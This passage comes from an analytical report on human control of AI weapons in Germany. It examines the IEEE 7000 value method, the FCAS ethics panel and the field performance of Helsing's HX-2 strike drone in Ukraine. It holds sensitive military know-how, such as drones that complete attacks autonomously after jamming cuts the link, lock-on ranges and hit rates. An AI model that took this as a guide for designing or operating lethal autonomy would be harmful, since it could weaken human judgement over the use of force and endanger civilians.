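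One officer supported this by arguing that an officer in a tent ten kilometres behind the front has always ordered troops to take a position and then had to trust them not to attack the village next to it. A colonel concluded that Auftragstaktik, the German practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them, is also the right philosophy for leading AI.

The comparison fails where Innere Führung matters most, because the officer in the tent can rely on troops to stop if they find the position full of refugees. Another of the ten interviewees said a main point of Innere Führung is that soldiers should pause and speak up when an order is obviously criminal or suicidal. Software cannot do that, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky themselves insist that an AI only functions and never acts in the full sense. If so, a commander who sends an AI loses the check of the soldiers' own conscience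 and should be more cautious than one who sends a platoon.

The delay also endangers people at the target, because vehicles can move and people arrive during the minutes when a drone flies on without a link. Willpower helps a commander live with that uncertainty, but it does not make those people any safer.

### The IEEE 7000 method

Hofstetter and Verbovszky propose using a standard called IEEE 7000 to translate the officers' values into software. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a worldwide professional body, published it in September 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization has since adopted it. The standard was originally aimed more at social media than at military hardware, and its members voted only narrowly to let it cover defence. Auditors can certify individual systems under it but not whole companies, so a manufacturer could not use one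 certified product to advertise itself as ethical.

The work goes through five steps, which the value lead guides.

1. **System.** The developers define exactly what they are examining. It may be only the AI software, or also the sensors and the outside suppliers of data.
2. **Context.** They describe where and how people will use the system. This determines the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests it affects.
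3. **Values.** The stakeholders look at the system through three ethical theories. Utilitarianism makes them consider its benefits and harms. Duty ethics makes them look for rules that hold regardless of the outcome, and virtue ethics makes them consider what the system will do to the character of the people who use it. The value lead sorts the answers into core values, such as human dignity, and the more concrete "value qualities" through which each one shows itself. The stakeholders approve the result and rank it.
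4. **Requirements.** The value lead turns the value qualities into "ethical value requirements", which may be technical, organisational or social. Each must be specific enough to test.
5. **Risks.** For every requirement, the value lead works out what could defeat it and which controls the developers need. Greater risks get more weight.

The method's main strength is that its tables link each stakeholder's statement to a function of the finished system, so an auditor could trace a button on the screen back to the person who asked for it. A company's general ethics statement does not allow this. The method's weakness is that a test can only show whether the system meets a requirement, and the requirement may express the value badly.

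### From human dignity to a button

Hofstetter and Verbovszky illustrate the method with the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank with two 35-millimetre guns and a crew of three. The Bundeswehr retired it more than a decade ago, and Ukraine now uses German Gepards mainly against drones. In the thought experiment, AI replaces the crew inside the tank, and they direct this "Smart Gepard" from a safe distance.

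The analysis depends on how the Smart Gepard is used. If it is only a demonstrator, it mainly concerns auditors, the Bundestag, procurement officials and AI researchers. If it is deployed in the war in Ukraine, it also concerns soldiers, civilians and the enemy's government. Virtue ethics raises a further concern that technical specifications normally omit, which is that operators far from the battlefield might become careless or come to see killing as trivial.

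Then one stakeholder demands that the AI must not open fire without permission. In the language of the standard, the value quality "human authorization of fire" now expresses the core value of human dignity. Hofstetter and Verbovszky describe three features that could put this into practice. The AI shows the operator the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary, in their example 98.9 per cent. A countdown shows how many more seconds firing would be useful. The human hands the engagement over to the AI by pushing a button.

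This puts a human in the loop, which is a stronger promise than Helsing's "in or on the loop". The demand was that the AI must not fire without permission, so the guns should not fire if the countdown reaches zero and nobody has pressed the button.

It is less clear that the operator exercises judgement. A person who sees only a number, a clock and a button cannot check whether the number is right, so they can only accept the machine's output or reject it on instinct.

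The number is also easy to misread, because the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile depends on how many of the aircraft in the area are hostile. Software might detect 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones. Where nine out of ten aircraft are hostile, 98.9 per cent of the flagged ones are hostile (0.9 × 0.99 ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10) ≈ 0.989). If the army moves the same Gepard to an airport where only one aircraft in ten is hostile, the share falls to 52 per cent, but the screen will still show 98.9 per cent if the software assumes the old mix of traffic.

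Even if the figure is correct, the risk of error accumulates over repeated decisions. If errors are independent, an operator who authorises fire 63 times at 98.9 per cent has an even chance of having fired at at least one wrong target (0.989⁶³ ≈ 0.5). The probability also does not account for where the wreck will come down, and the law of war obliges the operator to consider the people underneath.

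A countdown can help or harm. Without one, an operator may hurry for no reason. A Shahed attack drone flying at 180 km/h needs 80 seconds to cover four kilometres, roughly the range of the Gepard's guns, and a clock showing that most of that time remains encourages the operator to look again. But a jet at 900 km/h covers the same distance in 16 seconds. The operator therefore has the least time when a pilot's life is at stake, and a clock running down will push most people to press the button.

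Whether a quick confirmation is enough therefore depends largely on the target. It may be enough against uncrewed drones, where a slower procedure could lead to deaths on the ground. Against a helicopter with a crew, the number, the clock and the button do not seem enough to uphold human dignity. At the FCAS panel's meeting in 2020, Koch likewise distinguished between autonomous weapons used against machines and those used against people when he discussed which tasks to delegate.

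Hofstetter and Verbovszky see part of the danger. They write that operators must be able to rely on the calculation behind the display, and that developers may have to test the software on data it has never seen and publish the test data. They also refuse to treat the 98.9 per cent as an ordinary risk that a team can rank against others, because a wrong figure threatens human dignity. They call for a separate technology assessment of this risk, with precautions as early in development as possible.

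The method would also allow a better requirement than the example's "The countdown is correct", which is easy to test but concerns only the machine. A value lead could instead require trained operators to reject, in the time available, at least nine out of ten wrong targets that testers have mixed in with the right ones. This is just as measurable, and it would test whether human authorisation catches errors. If operators failed, the developers would have to show them more information or slow the process down.

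The Gepard example also leaves out jamming. A remote operator needs a connection to the guns, and if the enemy cuts it, a Gepard that needs human permission to fire can no longer defend anyone. The army would then face the same pressure as the makers of strike drones to let the machine continue without the operator.

### The manufacturer's interests

Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that stakeholders using the method must consider the weapon manufacturer's mission and vision when they rank their values, and that the company's "justified economic interests should and must be included".

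There is a sensible reason for this, since a requirement that would bankrupt the manufacturer protects nobody, and recording commercial motives in a table is better than leaving them hidden. But the manufacturer's interests enter at the stage where people decide which values matter most. A company that wants to sell to several armies may prefer a cheap display to a year of trials with operators, and the method contains no rule for when such an interest stops being justified. Hofstetter and Verbovszky recognise the danger. They blame cost pressure and the rush to market for a long decline in software quality, and cite the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as evidence.

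The value lead is supposed to be the safeguard, setting aside personal opinions and working only from what the stakeholders want, a virtue the study calls *apatheia*, from the Greek. That is a lot to ask of an employee, and even more of a founder. In GhostPlay, the value lead was the head of a firm that develops military AI, and the interviewers spoke only to officers. An army using IEEE 7000 could appoint its own value lead and invite people who represent civilians.

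### The FCAS panel

FCAS is a much larger project. The original plan was for a new fighter to enter service in 2040 with "remote carriers" (drones that scout, jam or attack), all connected by a shared data network. In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE founded an expert panel to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for FCAS, according to Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020). The defence ministry, the Foreign Office, foundations, universities and think tanks sent members.

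Airbus describes the panel as independent, but Airbus's head of FCAS, its chief architect for the project and its FCAS campaign manager all sat on it. Still, outside experts such as Frank Sauer could put their objections directly to the people who would design the system, which few critics of a weapon can do before it is built.

In *Ethics of defence*, a joint article from November 2020, the FCAS Forum's members took a high degree of automation for granted because they thought the system would be pointless without it. They wanted to find out how "an automated decision remains a human decision" and which role engineers must irrevocably reserve for a person. They promised the developers ethical requirements and a procedure for implementing them.

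"An automated decision remains a human decision" can mean that a person approves each attack or, more broadly, that people wrote the rules by which the machine attacks. Koch, one of the panel's two organisers, leans towards the broader meaning. In his 2021 article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he writes that official documents are misleading when they promise a human in the loop who can intervene at any time. He argues that responsibility is more fundamental, and that fully automated weapons on uncrewed platforms may be justifiable and even necessary in certain situations if engineers design them properly.

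Koch's main reason is speed. He told the panel in 2020 that people often have no time to react by hand to highly agile threats, such as an enemy's autonomous weapons. This is plainly true of missile defence. Yet Koch also writes that any responsible use of technology requires continuous controllability, and a weapon that nobody can contact does not seem to meet that requirement. He may mean that the weapon's behaviour stays predictable and within set limits. That would be a defensible engineering idea of control, but Baudissin was writing about the people behind the weapon, and on Koch's view some of them will have made their last decision long before the attack.

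Koch is stricter about what kind of AI may choose targets. At the same meeting he said that nobody should simply certify deep learning, the technique behind most image recognition, or use it to select and attack targets, because it identifies an object without explaining why. He wants to combine it with methods that reason from known facts, such as the plan of a building, which would make errors easier to trace. This gives manufacturers a more concrete rule than the usual talk about humans in or on the loop.

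Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, made another good suggestion that day. Engineers might build in points where the system interrupts operators and makes them question a decision. This is the opposite of the Gepard's countdown and much closer to Baudissin's wish to put people in situations that challenge their responsibility.

### What the engineers produced

The panel's discussions led to two pieces of technical work. Airbus engineers wrote a white paper and presented it to the panel in 2021. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and colleagues list eight uses of AI, from planning missions to cutting maintenance costs. They tried out a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI on one of these uses, the software that detects and identifies targets. They used two of the checklist's seven chapters, on transparency and accountability, and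 found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable.

This shows that the questions make sense for a weapon, but it doesn't show that the software would pass. Azzano and colleagues had not yet reached the chapter on human oversight, which matters more here than either of the two they tried. They call for meaningful human control "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", the same choice Helsing leaves open for the HX-2. Unlike Helsing, they define both terms. They also define a third, "human-out-of-the-loop", for systems that decide and act when no human can intervene. A strike drone that looks for its own target after losing its data link is out of the loop by that definition. They list loss of the data link among the problems for which engineers still have to work out what human control means.

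The second result is a simulator called the Ethical AI Demonstrator. In August 2021 Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the firm DMI Solutions to develop it with help from former fighter pilots. The simulator was meant to lay foundations for the future certification and ethical approval of FCAS, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*.

In the scenario Koch describes, a remote carrier flies ahead to find the vehicles of an enemy air-defence unit. The user operates its sensors, and the AI marks each vehicle on the screen with its type and a level of certainty. This resembles the display on the uncrewed Gepard, but the user can also open a confirmation dialogue for each object. The dialogue shows an enlarged image, highlights the parts on which the AI based its classification, and shows which sensor was decisive. It also helps the user check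 the attack against the rules of engagement, the army's instructions on when soldiers may use force.

This dialogue lets an operator disagree with the software for a reason. For example, if the software has classified a vehicle as a missile launcher because of a long tube on its roof, the operator may see that the tube is a ladder. Koch wants to prevent soldiers from confirming recommendations on trust alone, and the design of the dialogue follows from that principle.

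The dialogues are optional, so an operator can skip them under pressure, when they matter most. Explanations can also make people too trusting. An operator may be more likely to mistake the ladder for a missile once the software has outlined it in red. In experiments with civilian tasks, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

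The developers finished the simulator. The abstract of *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* describes a working simulation of target recognition with explanations on the operator's screen, and presents it as a contribution to discussion. It doesn't mention any measurement of whether operators caught more mistakes, though the simulator would be well suited to testing this.

In March 2023 the panel was still discussing basic questions. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) record members asking what humans should take over, where the system needs their control and what happens if communications fail. Participants cited the American Patriot air-defence system as an example of automation that had raised no significant questions in 30 years. Patriot is an odd example, because its crews shot down two allied jets in 2003.

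The panel also became less enthusiastic about IEEE 7000. In 2020 Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who helped to develop the standard, presented its approach, and Koch said the panel should definitely apply it to FCAS. Even then, some members objected that it would only produce another industry list of values. In March 2023 the panel heard reasons why the standard might not fully apply to FCAS, but the minutes do not list them. In the same year, Hofstetter and Verbovszky declared it fully applicable to defence. The two projects that went furthest in connecting weapons AI with Innere Führung therefore differed over the main tool for doing so.

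In *Responsible AI Implemented*, Koch and Florian Keisinger, Airbus's campaign manager for FCAS, later summed up the engineering side as three tasks. Engineers should design automation so that people can master every situation mentally and emotionally, find technical principles that make responsible use easier, and guarantee that human decision-makers always have full superiority over the opponent in information, decisions and options. The first task applies Baudissin's ideas well to engineering. The third is a military ambition, and no engineer can guarantee it. It can also conflict with the first, because the fastest way to outpace an opponent is to give one's own people less to decide.

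In a smaller study in March 2025, the sensor maker Hensoldt, which works with Helsing on the CA-1 combat jet, and another Fraunhofer institute examined AI for watching ships, protecting military camps and assessing threats in cities. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025) gives their more reassuring conclusion that armed forces can use AI responsibly if they consistently apply ethical principles. This is nearly circular, since applying ethical principles is most of what using AI responsibly means. The study also concerns reconnaissance, so it doesn't have to settle when a human approves an attack.

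### Helsing and the fate of FCAS

In 2023 the Bundeswehr's procurement office hired a consortium that included Helsing to develop the "AI backbone" of FCAS, the common infrastructure on which engineers are meant to train, test and run AI for the different aircraft. Whoever builds such a backbone strongly influences what later developers can easily check, for instance whether they can trace a wrong classification to the data that caused it.

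The panel's home page, the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists members from Airbus, Fraunhofer, the Foreign Office, universities and think tanks, but nobody from Helsing. The company did not yet exist when the panel first met, so its absence may not be significant, but one of the firms closest to the programme's AI was not a listed member of the group that discussed how to keep that AI under human control. The newest minutes on the page are from March 2023.

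The programme ran into trouble over other matters. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault argued throughout 2025 about who should lead work on the fighter, and the governments missed their own end-of-year deadline for a decision. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly doubted that Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The panel had expected demonstrators to fly in 2026, but by then the partners had not agreed to build them.

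Helsing's CA-1 is on a much shorter schedule, with deliveries planned before 2030. The panel is only advisory and covers only FCAS, so Helsing can ignore its work when designing the CA-1's controls. Helsing could also use the panel's work, since an operator on the ground who has to approve an air strike needs the same enlarged image and the same reasons as the operator in the simulator.

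## Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2 drones in Ukraine

Helsing has supplied Ukraine with two strike drones. The HF-1 combines a Ukrainian manufacturer's airframe with Helsing's software, while the HX-2 is entirely Helsing's own design. There are fairly good figures for how many drones reached Ukraine, but the figures for how many hit their targets conflict. Very little is public about who made which decisions before those strikes.

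### The HF-1

Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply 4,000 HF-1s. Calibre Defence reported that the company had delivered 1,950 by July 2025 and that Helsing said Ukrainian forces had used "several hundred" of them. Helsing's Simon Brünjes told reporters that the other 2,050 were still to come, according to Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine’s defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*.

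Few of those seem to have arrived. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's account of that report, Helsing had delivered around half of the 4,000 drones, hardly more than in July, and some 40 per cent of the delivered drones were still in Ukraine's stores. That would leave about 1,200 HF-1s that crews had used, lost or taken to their units.

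Critics in Ukraine had called the HF-1 too expensive and ineffective, and the two sides were switching the rest of the contract to the HX-2. Helsing said the contract had provided for this from the start. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why so many of the delivered drones stayed in storage.

The HF-1 ran the same software as the HX-2. Ukrinform reported in July 2025 that Ukrainian crews were already using the function that completes an approved attack even when the drone is jammed. They must have been using it on the HF-1, since the first HX-2s had only just reached Ukraine for qualification. Helsing also showed journalists videos of HF-1s attacking stationary and moving targets. Yet according to the ministry's presentation, neither model had the function Ukrinform described.

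### How many HX-2s Ukraine received

In February 2025 Helsing announced that it was producing 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine on top of the HF-1 order (Helsing, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an undisclosed international donor was paying. The donor was probably Germany, because Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), summarising the Bloomberg report, says that the German armed forces pay for Helsing's drones. A source told Rozouvan, in *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, that one of Ukraine's main requirements was for drones to withstand satellite-navigation jamming.

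The New York Times visited Helsing's factory in July 2026 and put the price of an HX-2 at about €17,500, according to 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026). The same summary dates the first HX-2 deliveries to late 2024. That date is hard to reconcile with Helsing's July 2025 account and may instead refer to the HF-1.

On 19 January 2026 Helsing said it was delivering several hundred HX-2s a month. About two weeks later it told Politico that only a "low double-digit" number had been deployed at the front. Both statements can be true if nearly all the drones were in depots, in transit or with crews in training, but in that case the delivery figures are almost no guide to combat use.

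### The leaked evaluation

Two sets of leaks appeared within about two weeks of each other, Bloomberg's first. Bloomberg drew on the presentation compiled by a unit under General Gunter Schneider, who had become head of the ministry's armed forces department in October. It also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones performed.

According to the presentation, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Militarnyi's *WELT* reported that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, which are probably among the easier faults to repair.

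The presentation also listed three AI functions that Helsing was supposed to provide on both drones: terminal guidance, midcourse guidance (which takes the drone to the target area) and visual target acquisition (which finds the target in the camera image). According to Kyiv Post, the drones had none of the components needed for these functions. Ukrainska Pravda reports only that some of the components were missing from the HX-2. The difference is large because a drone that lacked only terminal guidance could still use AI to reach the target area and find the target.

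A ministry spokeswoman said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

Die Welt and Politico then reported that the HX-2 had reached its target in five of 14 evaluated missions, or 36 per cent. *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), the European Centre for Counterterrorism and Intelligence Studies' repost of Politico's article, attributes most of the failures to technical problems, including unstable video transmission, limits in target acquisition and "rigid sensor systems".

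Other outlets describe the last fault differently. Militarnyi reports that a rigid touch control forced operators into risky manoeuvres, and Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?* also blames awkward touch controls. But Forsal's *Bundeswehra w szale dronowych zakupów. Helsing przed wielką szansą* describes a rigidly mounted sensor system, which makes more sense. If the camera cannot turn, the operator has to turn the whole drone to look at something, which could easily cause a crash close to the ground. "Touch control" is probably a mistranslation of "sensor". If so, the fault limited what the operator could see.

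The 25 per cent launch rate and the 36 per cent hit rate cannot describe the same 14 attempts, because a quarter of 14 is three or four launches, too few for five hits. If the 14 missions were the quarter that got off the catapult, crews would have tried to launch about 56 times and hit a target in only 9 per cent of those attempts. That many attempts would fit poorly with Helsing's "low double-digit" number, unless crews tried again with the same drones. The two figures more likely come from different periods or different ways of counting.

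### Did Russian jamming cause the misses?

Accounts disagree about how much Russian jamming contributed to the failures. Three of Bloomberg's sources said jamming near the front cut the links between Helsing's drones and their operators. Politico and Die Welt blamed most of the failures on the drone itself. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* gives the same 36 per cent figure but says a secret briefing from Kyiv blamed Russian jamming for it.

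Politico's account of the 14 missions deserves more weight because its reporters saw the ministry's information and listed specific faults. Bloomberg describes a German presentation and Militarnyi describes a Ukrainian document sent to the ministry, although Forsal treats both leaks as parts of one report. The two documents' authors may therefore have judged the causes differently.

They may also have given different names to the same failure. "Unstable video transmission" could mean that a jammer, a hill or a bad antenna broke up the picture on the operator's screen, and the crew can't always tell which.

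The cause matters for human control because different causes call for different remedies. A better antenna would give the operator the picture back, so they could decide late and change their mind. If jamming was the main problem, the obvious remedy is to let the software do more of the attack alone, which is what Helsing sells.

### Helsing's reply

Helsing rejected Bloomberg's report the day it appeared. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it at the front wanted more than 1,000 more. According to Helsing, the tests had been successful, Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use, and it was on the army's central ordering system. The company also said the HX-2 had consistently achieved hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It added that it welcomed scrutiny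 but could not tolerate misleading reporting.

Helsing told Bloomberg that it was unfamiliar with the presentation and disputed many of its findings, including the high failure rate at launch. It expected the trial results to carry over to the battlefield, "including under electronic warfare conditions". A spokesperson told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's source was an unverified internal document (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*).

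After the hit rate came out, Helsing argued that a low double-digit number of drones was too small a sample for reliable conclusions and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. It pointed to written test reports for the trials elsewhere. It declined to explain how the versions for different armies differ, citing confidentiality clauses.

The objection about the small sample is fair, but it applies equally to Helsing's claim in January that the front-line tests were a success. Two weeks after making that claim, the company said that too few drones had been used at the front to judge them. Soldiers in the testing unit may have had good reasons for their verdict that a hit rate does not reflect, but Helsing has not published them.

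The requests for more drones are some evidence that units found them useful, but not that they had a high hit rate. At €17,500 each, a drone that hits 36 per cent of the time costs about €49,000 per hit. That is cheap if the target is a rocket launcher worth millions, and cheaper still for a Ukrainian unit when a foreign donor pays. A commander could therefore reasonably have asked for 1,000 more HX-2s even if he believed everything in the leak.

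Helsing's statement of 19 January does not list the onboard AI functions of the drones that Ukraine tested. That list would have been the most useful thing to publish about human control.

### What five hits in 14 can show

The HX-2 scored five hits in 14 missions, a rate of 35.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have shifted this figure, runs from 16 to 61 per cent by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and from 13 to 65 per cent by a stricter method. The data therefore cannot show whether the HX-2's underlying hit rate is one in five or one in two.

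The figures rule out a hit rate near 100 per cent under those conditions. If the true rate had been 95 per cent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would have been about three in a billion, and even at 80 per cent it would have been about one in 2,600. Helsing is right that the sample is too small for a firm estimate, but it does show that the results from Germany, Britain and Kenya were not repeated on these missions.

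This calculation assumes that the missions were independent and typical. If one crew flew most of them with a bad batch of drones, the 14 missions provide less information than 14 independent tests would. The evaluators may also have selected missions that went wrong in order to learn from them. Either problem would make the figure a less reliable estimate of the HX-2's general performance, though nine of the 14 missions still failed.

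The rates reported since then are much higher.

| Where | Reported hit or success rate | Number of flights | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Britain and Kenya, before 2026 | Close to or at 100% | Not given | Helsing |
| Ukraine, published around 1 February 2026 | 36% | 14 | German defence ministry data in Politico |
| Lithuania, US Army exercise, 2026 | 88% | 17 | Großwald |
| Ukraine, July 2026 | About 70% | Not given | Helsing, in the New York Times |
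| Ukraine, 59th Brigade, by August 2026 | About 80% | Not given | Soldiers, in a UNITED24 Media video |
| Portugal, September and October 2026 | 100% | Not given | Helsing |

The 15 hits in 17 flights in Lithuania give an interval of 66 to 97 per cent for the hit rate. This does not overlap with the interval from the leaked evaluation, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime. The exercise in Lithuania was also easier than combat because the crew was not under fire.

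Helsing's figure of 70 per cent for Ukraine is the most interesting of the later ones because it comes from the manufacturer and is well below 100. It too is hard to reconcile with the leaked data unless something changed. If the true hit rate were 70 per cent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would be less than 1 per cent. Catapult repairs, better radios, software updates and more practised crews could all have improved the rate. Helsing may also count differently, for instance by leaving out drones that never reached the target area.

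### Combat use since early 2026

The HX-2 began to appear in Russian reports in March 2026. Litnarovych writes in *Russia Complains German AI-Powered HX-2 Drones Are Now Hunting Targets* that a Russian Telegram channel published pictures of what looked like HX-2 wreckage. Russian sources complained that the drones were hitting repair crews some way behind the front.

By August, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade were reporting in the UNITED24 video that about 80 per cent of the drones they launched hit their targets. They blamed the misses on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss, so the two problems Bloomberg had reported persisted, though apparently less often. DraftIDF summarises their account of a strike on a Russian multiple rocket launcher parked far from its firing position, beyond the reach of ordinary drones. The soldiers put the range at up to 88 kilometres, mentioned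 occasional defects in propellers and launchers, praised Helsing's round-the-clock support and asked for a bigger warhead. UNITED24 belongs to the Ukrainian state, which has little reason to embarrass a supplier, but the soldiers' complaints make the account more credible.

An unnamed defence industry source told Rozouvan in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 (*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026). The source said demand was growing because the drone could hit targets near Donetsk where Russian jamming of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, kept other drones away.

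The number is plausible. If only a few dozen HX-2s had reached the front by the start of February, nearly all of these missions took place in the following eight and a half months. Two thousand missions in that time would be about eight a day, and the Russian trade site VPK reports that one crew of the 59th Brigade can fly five to seven. That rate would use up around 235 drones a month if each flew once, which fits deliveries of several hundred.

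The claims are plausible but unconfirmed. Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express warned that they are hard to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*. That article attributes the claims to a source in the Ukrainian defence establishment, whereas Janes, which published Rozouvan's report, attributes them to industry. A reader of the Ukrainian version would therefore think the customer had vouched for the drone, when the praise may have come from someone with an interest in selling it.

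Helsing also told Rozouvan that the HX-2 had achieved a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials with the Portuguese armed forces, which ended on 14 October. The trials included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation all the way to the target. Such jamming is a hard test of the drone's navigation, but it may not affect the operator's video, because the data link uses different signals. The result therefore does not show how the HX-2 would have coped with the unstable video in the Ukrainian evaluation.

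Germany's procurement agency did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate in the country's November live-fire tests, UA.News reported, so the tests provide no figure to compare with Ukraine's.

### Who chose the targets

None of these rates measures human control. A hit counts the same whether the drone picked its own target or an operator steered it by hand the whole way. If a drone strikes the wrong lorry, a strict evaluator records a miss, but a crew that never learns of the mistake may report a success. The leaked figures also do not show what happened to the nine drones, each carrying a warhead, that failed to reach their targets. Some may have crashed in a field and others hit something else.

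If the HX-2s in the tests had no terminal guidance, a pilot had to steer them all the way to the target. Without target acquisition, a person also had to find the target in the video. Those drones would have met Helsing's promise to keep a human in the loop, but only because the company had not delivered the AI functions.

In that case the tests could not show whether the promise holds when the software works. The later leak suggests that at least some of the software was running, since evaluators complained of "limits in target acquisition", which presumably means that target acquisition worked to some degree. But the phrase could equally refer to a poor camera.

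More manual flying also does not guarantee better decisions. A pilot who is steering, navigating and coping with a bad connection has less attention left to judge whether the vehicle ahead is a wreck or whether someone is standing next to it. An operator who expects the video to cut out also has a reason to approve the target early, while it is still small on the screen. If the camera was fixed in place, looking for bystanders meant turning the drone away from the target.

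The Russian complaints about repair crews suggest that drone crews use the HX-2 against less obvious targets than tanks. The complaints come from one side in the war and concern wreckage that nobody has independently identified, so they are not evidence that an HX-2 hit the wrong people. Military repair crews are lawful targets, but their vans can look much like those of a civilian firm, and software that recognises a van cannot determine who employs the driver. Someone has to work that out from the surroundings, earlier reconnaissance and the behaviour of the people there.

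The best evidence that a person approves the target comes from crews in the 59th Brigade and near Pokrovsk, whose accounts agree on that point. These crews fly the drone, so their accounts are better evidence than a product page, but they describe how an attack normally goes. DraftIDF's summary of the strike on the rocket launcher does not indicate when the operator locked on, how clear the picture was or whether the link held until impact.

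As of December 2026, no known public log, video or interview shows when an operator approved a particular HX-2 attack and what they could see at the time. Even less is available for the HF-1, although Ukrainian crews had used several hundred by mid-2025. Ukraine has a reason for secrecy, since Russia could use a log of where links fail to decide where to put its jammers. That reason is much weaker for a mission flown a year ago with software that Helsing has since replaced.

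In October, an industry source said the HX-2 gives its user "complete control". In context, this means that the drone doesn't depend on Starlink, so no American company can cut it off. The user would have this kind of control even if the drone chose every target itself.

Brünjes said in July 2025 that in Ukraine the HX-2 turns back if its link fails before approval. That is still the clearest statement about this case, which is the hardest one. The drone had been through only a handful of tests at the time, but it has since flown, reportedly, thousands of missions, many of them in heavily jammed areas where turning back is the greatest disadvantage. Neither Helsing nor the Ukrainian army has publicly said whether the HX-2 still turns back in such cases.

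## How other AI-guided drones are used in Ukraine

Most crews on the front in Ukraine fly cheap Ukrainian or Russian drones and face the same jamming as HX-2 crews. What these crews let the software do is a good guide to what soldiers will eventually ask of Helsing. Usually a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. Since 2025, there have also been credible reports of both armies using drones that choose their own targets.

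### A pilot picks the target and software finishes the attack

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* in 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study describes how software takes over the drone's final approach.

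According to manufacturers, VGI-9 is among the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission and flies the drone towards the target area. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until it has left the jammed zone. The pilot then searches the video, with part of it enlarged on the screen, and locks on after recognising a target by eye. From then on, the software steers the drone to the target, even if the target is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot in the armour.

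Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on from further away has decided to attack before the link fails. CSIS put the usual lock-on distance in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier systems, and at two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, the drone covers one kilometre in 36 seconds, so nobody can call it back for about half a minute. If an HX-2 loses its link far from the target, that period can last minutes.

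In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), weapons expert Amy McAuliffe gives an example from November 2025. A Ukrainian operator chose what was probably a Russian tank, the drone then lost its link, and its software guided it to the target.

A person approved that attack, so a human was in the loop, but even specialists use the phrase loosely. Writing about the same kind of attack, Bondar describes Ukrainian practice as "human-in-the-loop" and elsewhere in the same study writes that a drone proceeds "without a human in the loop" once it has locked on.

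How much the pilot can see from a kilometre away is less certain. On an ordinary wide-angle camera (120 degrees across 1,280 pixels), a seven-metre tank at that distance is fewer than five pixels wide. The pilot therefore needs a narrower lens or a zoom, or has to rely heavily on the software. A speaker in Radio Svoboda's report on AI in the Ukrainian forces was delighted that the AI can mark a target with a small square from a kilometre away, when you may not even see it. A pilot who accepts such a mark is in the loop but is relying more on the software's identification than on their own view of the vehicle.

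### What guidance adds and how common it is

Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeed without this kind of guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. With guidance, a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Several organisations agreed on these figures, but they are estimates from interviews, not trial results. The 10 to 20 per cent figure does not apply to the best pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand. An attack counts as a success if the drone lands within what crews call a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

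The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, more cautiously claims that the guidance module it sells raises hit rates two- to fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A hit rate of 15 per cent would then rise to between 30 and 75 per cent.

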